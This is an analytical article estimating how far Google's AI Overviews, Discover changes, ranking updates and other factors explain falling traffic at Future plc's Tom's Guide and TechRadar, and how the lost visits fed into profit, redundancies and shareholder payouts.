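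Google has since released more numbers, but not the ones that would settle the argument. In July 2026 Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, said that AI features in Search send websites billions of clicks a week. Southern (2026) points out in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that nobody outside Google can check this. The figure is also not very informative. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining AI Overviews* that more than 2 billion people use Overviews each month. Two billion clicks a week would therefore be about one per user.

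Google repeated the figure on 1 December in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), which announced new data for website owners. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes another claim from the announcement, that 50% of sites that appear in Google's AI features every day get a higher click rate there than from Search overall.

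Early checks suggest that the other half may include many publishers. Wilson-Beales (2026) reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* that Google's claim was untrue of most of the websites he looked at, though he says they aren't a fair sample. Southern (2026) combined the figures for ten sites in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* and found that the click rate from AI features was less than half the rate from web search. Google's claim could still be correct, because a few large sites with low rates can pull down a combined figure.

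More importantly, the claim has almost no bearing on lost visits. For example, an article that ranks first might get 23 clicks per hundred searches without an Overview. With one, its ordinary link would get 12 clicks, as in the experiment, and a link inside the Overview might get another three. If the site's average click rate is 2%, because most of its articles rank much lower, the Overview link's 3% would be well above average, but the article would still have lost eight of its 23 visits.

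Website owners can see the new data in Search Console, a free Google tool. In June, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports showing how often a site's links appeared in AI features. The December update added the number of clicks. Google groups the searches by topic and withholds the individual ones, citing privacy. Future can now find out how many clicks TechRadar gets from Overviews and AI Mode, but not how many it would have had without them.

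Those clicks matter to some sites. One site that opted out of Google's AI features estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks (Southern, 2026). In the experiment, links inside Overviews brought about 8% of all clicks, as Agarwal and Sen wrote in a later article. Google could resolve most of the uncertainty about the effect of Overviews by hiding them from a random sample of its users and publishing the results. It very probably runs such tests already, since companies of its size rarely change a major product without them.

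### Which searches are most exposed

The risk varies greatly between searches. Researchers usually divide searches into informational (to find an answer), navigational (to reach a particular website) and transactional (to buy or do something). PPC Land and Search Engine Journal together report the following figures from the revised version of the experiment.

| Type of search | Share of all searches | How often an Overview appeared | Effect on clicks |
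|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 71% | 53% | Large fall |
| Navigational | 18% | 15% | No measurable change |
| Transactional | 12% | 6% | No measurable change |

Informational searches therefore produced more than nine in ten of the Overviews. The samples for the other two types were small, so the finding of "no measurable change" does not rule out a modest loss.

Even among informational searches, pages that answer narrow factual questions seem to lose the most visits. McPhee reports that views of Blood Cancer UK's leukaemia page fell by 53% and views of its myeloma page by 32%, while views of the charity's general information hub held fairly steady. There was no control group, but a general loss of interest in the charity wouldn't explain why some of its pages lost so many more views than others.

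How-to articles are vulnerable to AI Overviews because they answer informational searches, often long ones that start with "how", and a summary can reproduce a list of steps without losing much. Pages that answer the many small questions that bring people to technology sites, such as whether a certain phone has a headphone socket, are also vulnerable.

Searches for product reviews are harder to classify. "Best laptop" is short and has neither a verb nor a question word, so going by Pew's findings, it is less likely to trigger an Overview than the WhatsApp question. It also falls between two categories in the table, because the person searching wants information but intends to buy. In its August 2025 post, Google named in-depth reviews among the pages people still click on. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a November 2026 interview in which Reid made a similar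 distinction, saying that AI can easily replace some websites but not others.

Many people use a buying guide only to find its top recommendation, and an Overview can give them that. Others, such as a reader about to spend £800 on a laptop, may well want to see the test results and photographs before deciding. Future probably loses a smaller share of visits to buying guides than to how-to articles, but each lost visit to a buying guide costs it more because it loses the commission too.

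Searches for a publisher's own name used to be the safest, but Google now seems to show Overviews on many of those too. In autumn 2026 Ahrefs reported them on 83% of the brand-name searches it collected, and another marketer found them for 93 of 100 large companies, according to Search Engine Journal. The samples differ too much to compare these figures with the 15% in the table. A higher first term in the formula also doesn't necessarily mean more lost visits, because somebody who types "TechRadar" usually wants that site. Ahrefs didn't report whether these searchers still clicked.

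## How far the technology sites' audiences fell, and why

The 55% fall at Tom's Guide is in the number of people in the UK who visit the site in a month. The figure comes from Ipsos iris, an audience measurement service run by the research company Ipsos and endorsed by UKOM, the British industry's measurement body. Ipsos iris estimates how many people aged 15 or over used each website on a computer, phone or tablet, partly by tracking the devices of a panel of volunteers. Somebody who opens Tom's Guide twenty times in August counts once.

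Future's session figures count visits, search referrals count only the visits that begin with a click on a search result, and audience is the number of people who visit. The three can fall by very different amounts. For example, a hypothetical site might have 80 readers who each visit once a month from a Google search and 20 who each visit ten times a month through a bookmark. It has a monthly audience of 100 and 280 sessions. If half the visits from search disappear, search referrals fall by 50% and the audience by 40%, but sessions fall by only 14%.

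The 55% figure is therefore a good measure of Tom's Guide's loss of British readers, but not of its loss of visits worldwide.

### Tom's Guide and TechRadar

In January, Tobitt reported that Tom's Guide had a UK audience of 1.97 million in December 2025, after a fall of 36% in 18 months, which implies a starting audience of about 3.1 million (1.97 ÷ 0.64). A 55% fall from the same starting point leaves about 1.4 million in August 2026. So the site lost about 1.1 million readers in those 18 months, then nearly 600,000 more in the next eight, or 30% of its December audience.

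That is a fall of about 2.5% a month before December and more than 4% a month afterwards. The chart in Tobitt's October report also shows a gradual decline in 2024 and 2025 and a steeper one in 2026. The change of pace may look larger than it was, because a site that recommends things to buy usually gets more visitors in December than in August. The 55% figure compares one summer with another, so the season should affect it less.

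TechRadar's audience fell only 5% between July 2024 and December 2025, to 3.74 million. It lost about 200,000 readers, while Tom's Guide lost more than five times as many. The October chart shows that TechRadar's decline, like that of Tom's Guide, sped up in 2026. The size of its 2026 fall is unclear, but it was presumably smaller than that of Tom's Guide, which Press Gazette chose for its headline figure. If TechRadar had also lost 30% of its December audience, it would have had about 2.6 million readers in August.

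### Future's own figures

Future reports one combined sessions figure for all its consumer websites in every country. It reported an average of 317 million sessions a month for the year to September 2025. Its half-year results give monthly averages of 328 million for the first half of that year and 278 million for the six months to March 2026. On the December 2025 results call, chief financial officer Sharjeel Suleman said sessions fell by 10% over the year to September 2025 and by 16% in its second half, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Future H2 2025 Earnings Report* (2025). Averages for the other half-years can be calculated from these figures.

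| Six months to | Average monthly sessions | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | about 340m (implied) | |
| September 2024 | about 364m (implied) | |
| March 2025 | 328m | about −4% (implied) |
| September 2025 | about 306m (implied) | −16% |
| March 2026 | 278m | −15% |

Over the same year to March 2026, the audience Future reaches away from its websites fell only slightly, from 250 million to 247 million. Future plc's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025) breaks down an earlier total of 250 million into 223 million on social media, 15 million for email newsletters and 12 million on Apple News. Future adds these users to its website sessions to get a "total digital audience", which fell by 9%, but this total mixes people with visits. The steady social media figure isn't very reassuring either, because if it counts followers, it would still include somebody who stopped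 reading TechRadar's posts a year ago.

Future has also given a third figure, about 20%, which is hard to reconcile with the others. On 31 March 2026, Future plc warned in its *Pre-close trading update* (2026) that shifts in the audience from Google search had been "more pronounced than anticipated", but gave no number. On a call that day, Suleman said audiences were down about 20% in the first half, similar to the half before, according to MarketBeat's *Future H1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Six weeks later, Future reported the 15% fall in sessions.

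He was probably rounding loosely before the final figures were ready. He described the two halves as similar, and the session figures for them are 16% and 15%. He may instead have been thinking of visits from Google. A chart that Future plc (2025) published with its annual results shows 27% of online users coming from search and 47% from another source, almost certainly Google Discover. On the December call, a Barclays analyst remarked on how big Discover was in the chart. Google therefore supplied about 74% of visits, and if all other sources held steady, a 15% fall in total sessions would require a 20% fall in visits from Google.

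Future's sessions declined at about the same rate in the half-year to March 2026 as in the half-year before it. Ponsford (2026), in *Future share price plummets after warning Google traffic loss has worsened*, compared the 20% fall with the previous year's 10% and saw a "sharp acceleration", but the 10% is the average of a half-year in which sessions hardly fell and one in which they fell by 16%. Tom's Guide's British audience did fall faster in 2026, but that is one site in one country.

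### Whether the timing fits AI Overviews

Press Gazette measures Tom's Guide's decline from just before Google launched AI Overviews in the UK. Measuring from that date means attributing to Overviews the effects of everything that happened in the following two years, including the launch of AI Mode in July 2025.

The large falls in Future's sessions began in spring 2025, months after Google launched Overviews in the US and the UK. Sessions were at their highest level in the table in April to September 2024, the six months that included both launches. In February 2025 Future still described sessions as "broadly stable", according to Morningstar's *Future on track for annual profit decline as UK market remains tough*.

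The delay doesn't rule out Overviews as the cause, because Google at first showed them on far fewer searches. In December 2025 Suleman said they had grown rapidly over the previous six months and now appeared on about 50% of Future's "key terms", the search phrases it values and tracks. By May 2026 the figure was about 65%, though according to Barchart's summary of that month's results call, he said the increase had slowed. Sessions fell most as Overviews spread, as one would expect if Overviews were reducing them.

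AI Overviews may explain less than half of the fall in sessions. If 50% of the searches that brought up Future's sites showed an Overview, and Overviews cut clicks by 38% to 48%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Future would have lost 19% to 24% of its visits from Google Search. Search still brought in about 83 million visits a month in the half-year to September 2025, or 27% of sessions, so the loss would be 20 to 26 million visits a month. Total monthly sessions had fallen by about 58 million from a year earlier.

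By this rough estimate, Overviews explain between a third and just under half of the fall. The true effect may be smaller, because Overviews reached 50% of key terms only towards the end of the period and some were already there a year earlier. But it may be larger on phones, which the experiment didn't cover.

Even on generous assumptions, AI Overviews don't account for all of the fall in Tom's Guide's audience. If all its readers came from Google Search, and Overviews appeared on 65% of those searches and cut clicks on them by 48%, the site would lose 31% of its visits. The share of monthly readers lost would be no higher, because some people who skip one visit still make another that month. Tom's Guide would therefore have had at least about 2.1 million readers in August 2026, but it had about 1.4 million.

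Tom's Guide may be more exposed to Overviews than the average Future site, especially if it relies on how-to articles. But a 48% cut in clicks would not produce a 55% fall in readers, even if every search showed an Overview. Links in second and third place lost slightly more than 55% of their clicks in the experiment, so Overviews could explain the whole decline only if they appeared on almost every search and Tom's Guide usually ranked below first.

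The faster fall in 2026 is particularly hard to explain by Overviews alone. An increase from 50% to 65% in the share of searches showing an Overview would reduce the remaining search visits by between 7% and 10%, but Tom's Guide lost 30% of its remaining readers between December and August. Unless its own searches changed much more than Future's key terms did, most of that loss must have had another cause.

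### Google Discover

Discover picks articles based on what people have read before, not in answer to a search, so no AI Overview can appear above them. If Overviews were the main reason for Future's decline, visits from Discover should have fallen much less than visits from Search.

MarketBeat reports that when an analyst asked about traffic from Google Discover and Google Search on the March call, Suleman said both were down by "relatively similar" amounts. Discover had supplied far more visits to begin with, so a similar percentage fall means Future lost more visits from Discover than from Search. If Google accounted for the whole loss of 50 million monthly sessions in the half-year to March 2026, and the shares in the annual results still applied, about 32 million of the lost sessions would have come from Discover and 18 million from Search.

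This is probably the strongest evidence against equating the decline in search with AI Overviews, at least for the company as a whole. The technology sites may well differ because they probably rely more on Search, but Future doesn't publish the split for each site.

Ponsford reports that Google had downgraded publishers' posts in Discover in favour of YouTube and X. In February 2026 Google also made what Suleman called Discover's first algorithm update. He named it among the causes of the 15% fall in sessions, but it can have affected only the last two months of that half-year, and sessions had already fallen by 16% in the half before. The update also came too late to explain Tom's Guide's 36% fall by December, but it could have contributed to the site's faster decline in 2026 if Tom's Guide got many of its British readers from Discover.

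By the summer Google was also putting AI summaries into Discover. *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a two-sentence summary of a story about Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert. The summary drew on 14 publishers, but Nicola Agius, who oversees search and Discover at the newspaper group Reach, could click through to only one of them. Google was using the feature sporadically in June, so it probably had little effect on Tom's Guide's August figure. If Google uses it widely, Discover will start to take visits from publishers much as Overviews do.

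Future's reliance on Discover had already worried investors. The Barclays analyst pointed out in December that Google could change the feed whenever it wanted, or drop it. Li Ying replied that Future's audience was diversified and that the company had people dedicated to handling algorithm changes.

### Search rankings and the position of ordinary results

Suleman said sessions had also fallen because Google had moved ordinary results lower on the page and updated its algorithms. Li Ying had told investors in March that things had become tougher, "with organic search results being further down".

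An Overview pushes the ordinary links down the page, so lower placement is only partly a separate cause. Google also puts advertisements, shopping listings, videos and forum posts above those links. A search for "best laptop" attracts many advertisers, so a buying guide can be far down the page even without an Overview.

An algorithm update mostly moves clicks from one website to another, whereas Overviews reduce clicks for nearly every site. If Google ranks Tom's Guide sixth instead of second, another site gains most of the visits that Tom's Guide loses. A ranking change could therefore cause a very large fall at a single site within a few weeks. Overviews would be unlikely to do that unless Google suddenly showed many more of them.

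Google was carrying out another update when Suleman spoke on 31 March. *Biggest UK local newsbrands* (Brooker, 2026) reports that most of Britain's biggest local news websites lost both readers and reading time in April. Reach's sites did worst, and the article's headline links the falls to Google's algorithm changes. Local papers and gadget reviews have little in common except their dependence on Google, so the falls make it more likely that the spring changes hurt Tom's Guide too. However, the data cover only one month, and Overviews were spreading at the same time.

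### Chatbots, weaker demand and fewer writers

Some readers may have stopped using Google for these questions. A person who asks ChatGPT which laptop to buy never sees an Overview, but TechRadar still loses the visit. Li Ying told investors in December that Profound, an analytics company, ranked TechRadar as the third most cited source on ChatGPT. He presented this as an opportunity, but it also suggests that people can get at least some of TechRadar's advice without visiting the site.

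Suleman said on the same call that the use of Google Search had not fallen and that AI search was growing alongside it, which is some evidence against chatbots as a main cause. But searches on one subject could have fallen while the total held steady, and people who read about gadgets are probably quicker than most to try a chatbot. A survey by the regulator Ofcom found that one in five Britons now use AI to get news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Getting news is rather different from choosing a laptop, so the survey doesn't show how many visits review sites lose to AI.

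People may also have been less interested in buying gadgets. In December Suleman partly blamed lower consumer confidence for a poor half-year for affiliate income. The average order had stayed the same size despite inflation, because readers were making fewer expensive purchases. He said much the same in May. People who put off buying a laptop have less reason to look for laptop reviews, but people who are short of money may also read more reviews before they buy, so it is unclear whether lower confidence reduces traffic or increases it.

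Tobitt (2025), in *Future takes action on ‘Google Zero’ as revenue declines*, reports that sessions rose at Future's women's and wealth titles in the year when total sessions fell by 10%. A problem with Future's software or its standing at Google would probably have hurt those titles too. The technology sites' decline is therefore more likely to depend on their subject, possibly because of Overviews or weak demand for gadgets, or on where their readers come from. Kiplinger, a personal finance title, grew through social media, email and links from other websites, so its growth is weak evidence of how its search visits changed.

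Finally, the January cuts may also have reduced the audience. TechRadar and Tom's Guide both lost readers faster after them. A site with fewer writers publishes fewer articles and updates its buying guides less often, so Search and Discover have less to show. If the cuts did reduce the audience, the first round helped cause the decline that Li Ying gave as the reason for the second.

The order of events fits this explanation, but no article counts have been published to test it. The January cuts can't explain the 1.1 million readers Tom's Guide had already lost by December. Future spent £2.7m on redundancies in the year to September 2025, so some staff had left earlier, though not necessarily from the technology sites.

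### Why Tom's Guide fell further than TechRadar

In the period up to December 2025, Tom's Guide lost a third of its audience relative to TechRadar's. The two sites have the same owner and review many of the same products, and their British readers use the same version of Google, so Overviews, chatbots and weak demand for laptops should have hurt both. Any explanation for the period also has to account for the difference between them.

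One possible explanation is that the two sites publish different mixes of articles, which fits Press Gazette's descriptions of them. If Tom's Guide relied more on how-to articles and buying guides, and TechRadar more on news, Overviews would have taken a larger share of Tom's Guide's visits. A summary is less likely to satisfy somebody who wants news about a phone released that day.

TechRadar may also have more regular readers, which would make its losses harder to see in Ipsos iris. Somebody who used to reach the site through five searches a month and now does so through two still counts as one reader. TechRadar could therefore have lost many visits by December while its audience fell by only 5%. Repeat visits would have hidden less of any loss at Tom's Guide if its readers typically search once, choose a product and don't come back.

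Or Google may have started to rank TechRadar higher and Tom's Guide lower. The two compete for searches such as "best laptop", so TechRadar could have gained some of the readers that Tom's Guide lost. In that case, Overviews could have been reducing visits to both sites, while TechRadar's better rankings made up for most of its loss.

Future could settle much of this from its own records, because Google Analytics separates Search visits from other visits, and Search Console reports Discover separately. If Tom's Guide lost readers mainly on searches where it still ranks as high as before, Overviews are probably the cause. If its rankings fell first, or if most of the missing visits used to come from Discover, Overviews explain much less of the loss.

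## How lost visits became lower profit and fewer jobs

Fewer visits hurt Future most in affiliate income and programmatic advertising, which depend directly on visits. Affiliate income fell from £44.5m in the half-year to March 2025 to £32.3m in the half-year to March 2026. Programmatic advertising fell organically by 19% in the UK and 16% in the US. Over the same period, group revenue fell by £29.3m and adjusted EBITDA by £26.5m, so profit fell by about 90p for every pound of lost revenue.

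### Where the revenue fell

The figures in the table come from Future's half-year results.

| Source of revenue | Six months to March 2025 | Six months to March 2026 | Change | Organic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate income | £44.5m | £32.3m | −£12.2m | −24% |
| US digital advertising | £48.8m | £44.3m | −£4.5m | −4% |
| UK digital advertising | £22.5m | £25.2m | +£2.7m | +1% |
| Other consumer media | £12.8m | £14.1m | +£1.3m | +10% |
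| Consumer magazines | £127.4m | £119.3m | −£8.1m | −4% |
| Go.Compare | £95.3m | £89.8m | −£5.5m | −6% |
| Business media | £27.1m | £24.1m | −£3.0m | −7% |
| Group | £378.4m | £349.1m | −£29.3m | −6% |

Digital advertising fell by only £1.8m because direct advertising grew by 8%, which offset most of the fall in programmatic. Future doesn't publish programmatic income in pounds, but it was about a third of the £69.5m digital advertising total in the later half-year, or about £23m. Eight percentage points of advertising revenue had moved from programmatic to direct since the year before, so programmatic must have made up about 41% of the earlier £71.3m, or about £29m. These estimates suggest that Future lost about £6m of programmatic income, and about £18m from programmatic and affiliates together.

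Several of the other losses had little to do with Google. Exchange rates reduced the group's revenue by about 2%, or £7m to £8m. Excluding a premium book that Future published for Rolex in the earlier half-year, magazine revenue fell by only 1% organically, so the book probably brought in about £4m. Go.Compare handled fewer car insurance quotes because premiums had fallen and drivers had less to gain by switching.

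SheerLuxe, the publisher Future bought in January 2026, added revenue for the last ten weeks of the half-year. BusinessCloud reports that half-year revenue would have been £354m if Future had owned SheerLuxe from the start of October. That is £4.9m more than actual revenue, for 16 extra weeks of ownership, so the ten weeks probably brought in about £3m.

Website sessions fell by 15% and programmatic advertising income by only slightly more, so nearly all of that loss in income came from having fewer visits. Affiliate commission fell by 24%, so each visit earned about 11% less commission than before (1 − 0.76/0.85).

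Commission may have fallen faster than visits because people bought fewer expensive products, which Suleman had blamed on lower consumer confidence. The lost visits may also have been worth more than average, as they would be if Overviews and lower rankings took readers away from buying guides in particular. Income from vouchers, the discount codes that Future's sites publish, fell by only 6%, so income from product recommendations must have fallen by more than 24%.

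### Why profit fell almost as much as revenue

A buying guide costs about the same to produce however few people use it. The invented laptop guide earned £3,600 from advertising and £15,000 in commission. In the table, its advertising income falls by 17% a year and its commission by 24%, while Future is assumed to spend £12,000 every year on testing the laptops and keeping the guide up to date.

| | At first | After one year | After two years |
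|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | £3,600 | £2,990 | £2,480 |
| Commission | £15,000 | £11,400 | £8,660 |
| Cost of the guide | £12,000 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Profit | £6,600 | £2,390 | −£860 |

In the first year, income falls by 23% and profit by 64%. By the second year, the guide still has more than half its readers but is losing money, so Future would do better to stop updating it. The cost of updating the guide doesn't fall when it loses readers, whereas a magazine that loses a tenth of its buyers can print and deliver fewer copies.

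Future's costs, calculated as revenue minus adjusted EBITDA, fell by only £2.8m, or 1%, from £268.6m in the earlier half-year to £265.8m in the later one. The cost of sales, which includes distribution, fell by 4%. Future's "other costs" rose by 1% because of the annual pay rise and the addition of SheerLuxe's costs, even though Future had closed some brands.

The 90% figure covers the whole group, including magazines and Go.Compare, and would have been lower if Future hadn't raised pay in the same year. It therefore doesn't mean that 90% of affiliate and programmatic income is profit. If 80% to 100% of the £18m lost from programmatic and affiliates would have been profit, that loss accounts for between half and two-thirds of the fall in EBITDA. Exchange rates account for roughly another £2m, since EBITDA fell by 24% as reported but by 22% at constant rates.

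Growth in direct advertising replaced most of the lost revenue but less of the lost profit. Future has to pay people to sell direct campaigns, and often to write sponsored articles or film videos for them, so a pound of direct revenue leaves less profit than a pound of programmatic revenue. Future largely blames this change in its revenue mix for the lower profit margin.

Pre-tax profit fell much further than EBITDA, by 67% to £18.4m. It is also reduced by interest and £9.7m of transaction and integration costs, mostly from the purchase of SheerLuxe, so the 67% fall is a poor measure of the damage from lost search visits.

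### Whether search affects 16% or 60% of revenue

Li Ying says that the disruption affects only 16% of revenue, while Tobitt attributes at least 60% to brands that rely on Google. Both figures are correct. They differ because Li Ying groups revenue by type of income and Tobitt groups it by brand.

Suppose a technology site earns £10m a year, with £4m from programmatic advertising and affiliates, £3m from direct advertising and £3m from a magazine. If the site gets most of its readers from Google, all £10m counts towards the 60%, including the magazine revenue, but only the £4m from programmatic advertising and affiliates counts towards the 16%. A brand with few readers from Google adds nothing to the 60%, but any programmatic advertising on its website still counts towards the 16%.

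Future published a growth rate for each of its four brand categories, which allows an estimate of how much each contributed to the fall in revenue.

| Category | Share of revenue | Revenue in the half-year | Growth rate | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination brands | 9% | £31m | +5% | +£1.5m |
| Brands in transition | 45% | £157m | −5% | −£8m |
| Non-diversified brands | 15% | £52m | −18% | −£11.5m |
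| Portfolio brands | 31% | £108m | −7% | −£8m |

The non-diversified brands, which depend most on Google, lost the most money although they bring in only 15% of revenue. The brands in transition lost about £8m, but Go.Compare is one of them and lost £5.5m by itself. Without Go.Compare, the other brands in transition shrank by only about 4%. The damage is therefore much more concentrated than the 60% suggests. (The 15% and the 16% are nearly the same size by coincidence.)

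Future doesn't name the brands in each category. Tom's Guide lost many British readers, so it would fit among the non-diversified brands, but it also has no print business and its reviews are well known, so it might equally be in transition. Portfolio brands don't depend heavily on Google and still shrank by 7%, so an 18% decline can't all be due to search.

The 16% share also understates the damage because it shrinks as Future loses more affiliate and programmatic income. This income was about £55m in the half-year to March 2026, down from about £74m a year earlier by the estimate above, when it was between 19% and 20% of revenue. If Future lost all of it, the share would fall to zero. The 16% is also a share of revenue, and this income matters more to profit. If Future lost another fifth of the £55m and saved nothing in costs, its half-year EBITDA would fall by £11m, or 13%.

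The 16% also excludes the effect on Go.Compare, which buys advertisements next to search results and pays for each click. In its half-year results, Future attributed part of the change in its cost of sales to "inflation" in pay-per-click prices. According to Morningstar's *Future holds guidance as interim earnings fall on hit to advertising*, Future said in March that the changes in Google search had caused this inflation across the industry.

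Companies that get fewer free visits from Google plausibly bid more for advertisements, which raises the auction price. For example, if Go.Compare earns £50 when somebody buys a policy and spends £20 on clicks to find that person, it keeps £30. If the clicks cost £25, it keeps £25. Its revenue is still £50, so a figure for the share of revenue affected by search would not reflect the lower profit. Insurers and rival comparison sites might also have bid more for unrelated reasons, and Future doesn't give the size of the increase.

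Adding Go.Compare's 26% of revenue to the 16% gives about 42%, a reasonable upper estimate of the share of revenue from businesses where Google's changes directly affect income or costs, although many people go to Go.Compare without clicking on an advertisement.

### From a forecast of growth to an annual loss

In December 2025, Future still expected organic revenue to grow in the year to September 2026, with an adjusted EBITDA margin of around 30%, RTTNews reported. In February, after four months of trading, it was still on track to meet analysts' average forecasts of £745m in revenue and £224m in EBITDA, according to AJ Bell's *Future sees full-year performance aligning with market expectations*.

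On 31 March Future cut its forecast to a margin of 24% to 25% for the half-year just ending and 25% to 27% for the full year. Li Ying said he was disappointed by "the impact of the changes in the search ecosystem", as quoted in InPublishing's *Future plc releases pre-close trading update*. Six weeks later, analysts' average forecast for EBITDA was £183m, about £41m lower than in February.

The result was close to that lower forecast. Business Quarter reports revenue of £710.4m for the year and adjusted EBITDA of £180.1m, a margin of 25%. Subtracting the published half-year figures from the full-year ones gives the figures for the second half of each year.

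| Six months to | Revenue | Adjusted EBITDA | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | £378.4m | £109.8m | 29% |
| September 2025 | £360.8m | £113.6m | 31% |
| March 2026 | £349.1m | £83.3m | 24% |
| September 2026 | £361.3m | £96.8m | 27% |

Revenue in the six months to September 2026 was slightly higher than a year earlier, but EBITDA was £16.8m lower. SheerLuxe probably brought in about £8m of that revenue, so revenue from the rest of the company fell by around 2%. That decline is too small to explain a 15% fall in profit by itself. Future was still replacing very profitable income with less profitable income, while its wages were rising and its search advertising may have been getting more expensive.

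Future told staff about the October redundancies in the week of its 30 September trading update. By then the directors had figures for nearly the whole year and must have known roughly how much profit had fallen.

Future reported a pre-tax loss of £231.1m in its full-year results in early December, compared with a profit of £91.9m the year before. Most of the change came from a goodwill impairment of £264.7m. A company has to check regularly whether the businesses it has bought are still worth the amount on its balance sheet. If Future expected one of them to make £10m a year indefinitely, and discounted future income at 10% a year, the business would be worth £100m. If it cut the forecast to £7m, the value would fall to £70m. If the balance sheet still listed the business at £95m, Future would have to record the £25m difference as a loss.

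Business Quarter reports that the impairment followed lower revenue forecasts for both consumer and business publishing. The impairment wrote off about a quarter of the goodwill that Future had in March. Lost search traffic explains lower forecasts much better at TechRadar, a consumer title, than at a business newsletter. Consumer publishing is far larger than business publishing, so it probably accounts for most of the charge.

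Investors had already lowered their valuation of the company. Tobitt put its stock market value at £280m in May, when its balance sheet still showed net assets of about £1bn. Under accounting standards, a gap like that is a sign that assets may be impaired.

An impairment isn't a cash payment, so the loss didn't leave Future short of money for wages. Business Quarter reports that net free cash flow rose by 22%, to £126.5m. Conway gives operating cash flow, a broader measure, as £174.8m, down 7%. But even without the £264.7m impairment, pre-tax profit would have been £33.6m, 63% less than the year before.

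The forecasts for the year to September 2027 are lower again. Future expects organic revenue to fall by a low single-digit percentage and the margin to be between 22% and 24%. Before allowing for the sale of the business division, revenue of about £700m would produce EBITDA of £154m to £168m, so Future expects to lose at least another £12m of profit.

### Why Future cut jobs

Pay makes up 67% of Future's "other costs". These were roughly £160m in the half-year, which puts pay at a little over £100m. Both amounts are estimates based on the published percentages (a 4% fall in the cost of sales and a 1% rise in other costs) and a £2.8m fall in total costs. Because the percentages are rounded, the estimate for pay could be nearly £20m too high or too low, but pay is clearly one of the company's largest expenses.

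Most of the cost of sales is harder to cut without losing revenue. Future has to print and deliver the magazines it sells, and Go.Compare would lose customers if it stopped advertising. Future could save some money on offices, software and professional fees, but large cost cuts almost have to include pay.

Future announced its plan for such a reduction with its results in December 2025. The programme is supposed to save £20m a year by the financial year ending in September 2028, with £5m of savings in the year to September 2026. The savings were to come from functions "from back-office to front office", and Future says it is also using technology, including AI, to reduce costs. Software could therefore replace some of the jobs, even at sites that haven't lost readers.

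If two-thirds of the £20m comes from pay, and an average job costs the company £60,000 a year including taxes and pension contributions, the programme would remove about 220 jobs. The £60,000 is an invented figure, and Future can also save on pay by leaving vacancies unfilled. At £60,000 a job, January's net loss of 30 jobs saves £1.8m a year, about 4% of the £43.3m fall in adjusted EBITDA over the year.

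Pay rises can easily use up savings of this size. A 3% rise on half-year pay of £105m costs a little over £3m, or more than £6m a year, which exceeds the £5m Future hoped to save in the programme's first year. This extra pay helps to explain why "other costs" rose despite the January redundancies, which came too late to save much by March.

Redundancies also cost money at first. Future spent £2.9m on restructuring in the half-year and classed it as exceptional, so its adjusted EBITDA includes the savings from job cuts but not the cost of making them.

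The fall in profit is unlikely to have caused the January redundancies, because Future proposed them a month after it forecast growth and a few weeks before it confirmed that it was on track for EBITDA of £224m. Presumably, Future was either responding to the fall in visits, which had begun in spring 2025, or would have made these cuts anyway under the efficiency programme. The October redundancies followed the cut in the forecast and two half-years of much lower profit, so lost search income is a more likely cause of them than of the January ones.

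It also makes sense that the technology sites lost more jobs than a title like *The Week Junior*, whose subscriptions were growing. Technology sites probably earn a large share of their income from affiliate commissions and programmatic advertising, and the laptop example applies to many of their articles. When enough guides no longer earn back the cost of testing products and writing about them, Future has less reason to employ the people who do that work.

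The sale of the business division may lead to further cuts. Future will be left with £1.9m of costs that it used to share with the division, and plans to remove them by September 2028.

### The money for shareholders and SheerLuxe

Future returned £52.9m to shareholders in the same half-year as the January redundancies, £36.9m through share buybacks and £16.0m in dividends. It also paid £39.9m for SheerLuxe. If each job cost £60,000 a year, the £52.9m would have paid for the 30 jobs lost in January for 29 years.

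This comparison shows that Future wasn't short of cash, but not that it should have kept the jobs. Salaries recur every year, and a company that spends its spare cash on articles that too few people read will still be losing money when the cash runs out. A more serious objection to the cuts is that Future could have used the money to give the technology sites more time to find readers elsewhere.

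The board had better reasons for some of the payments than for others. The dividend is the easiest to defend, because the board proposed it in December 2025, when it still expected growth. At 17p a share, it was five times the previous dividend, and Vox Markets reported that the shares rose on the day. Future said the increase signalled confidence in its future earnings. That confidence was misplaced, but Future had already paid the dividend when it cut its forecast.

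Future's case for the buybacks is weaker. Its policy is to return enough spare cash to shareholders to stop its net debt from falling below one year's EBITDA. Net debt was 1.3 times EBITDA in September 2025, so the policy didn't require Future to return anything. By March 2026 the ratio had risen to 1.6, partly because EBITDA had fallen. Even without new borrowing, it would have risen to about 1.4. Yet on 31 March, in the statement that cut its profit forecast, Future said it was accelerating the buyback.

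The board also believed the shares were too cheap. If it was right, buying them was a good investment for the remaining shareholders. Changes in Future's share capital imply that it bought about 6.7m shares in the half-year, at an average of roughly £5.40. In May, when Tobitt valued the company at £280m, each share was worth about £3. The shares may recover, but Future would have paid much less if it had waited until May.

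Buybacks also make earnings per share look better, because the profit is divided among fewer shares. Adjusted basic earnings per share fell by 22% in the half-year, from 60.2p to 46.9p. Multiplying these figures by the average number of shares in each period shows that the underlying profit fell by about a third, from £65.9m to £43.8m. Future's *Total Voting Rights* (2026) gives 88.7m shares at the end of September, compared with about 100m a year earlier.

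Buying SheerLuxe is a different kind of spending because it should add to profit every year. If SheerLuxe grows, it could help pay for jobs elsewhere at Future. But Future borrowed to buy it, drawing a net £54m from its bank facilities during the half-year. The purchase and the payments to shareholders together came to £92.8m, slightly more than the £91.1m of adjusted free cash flow, from which Future still had to pay interest and tax.

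The obvious alternative to the payments was to repay debt. Most of Future's borrowing was at fixed rates, which averaged 6.75%. At that rate, repaying £52.9m would have saved about £3.6m a year in interest, enough to pay for 60 jobs at £60,000 each. Shareholders would have given up the dividend and the buybacks but owned a company with less debt.

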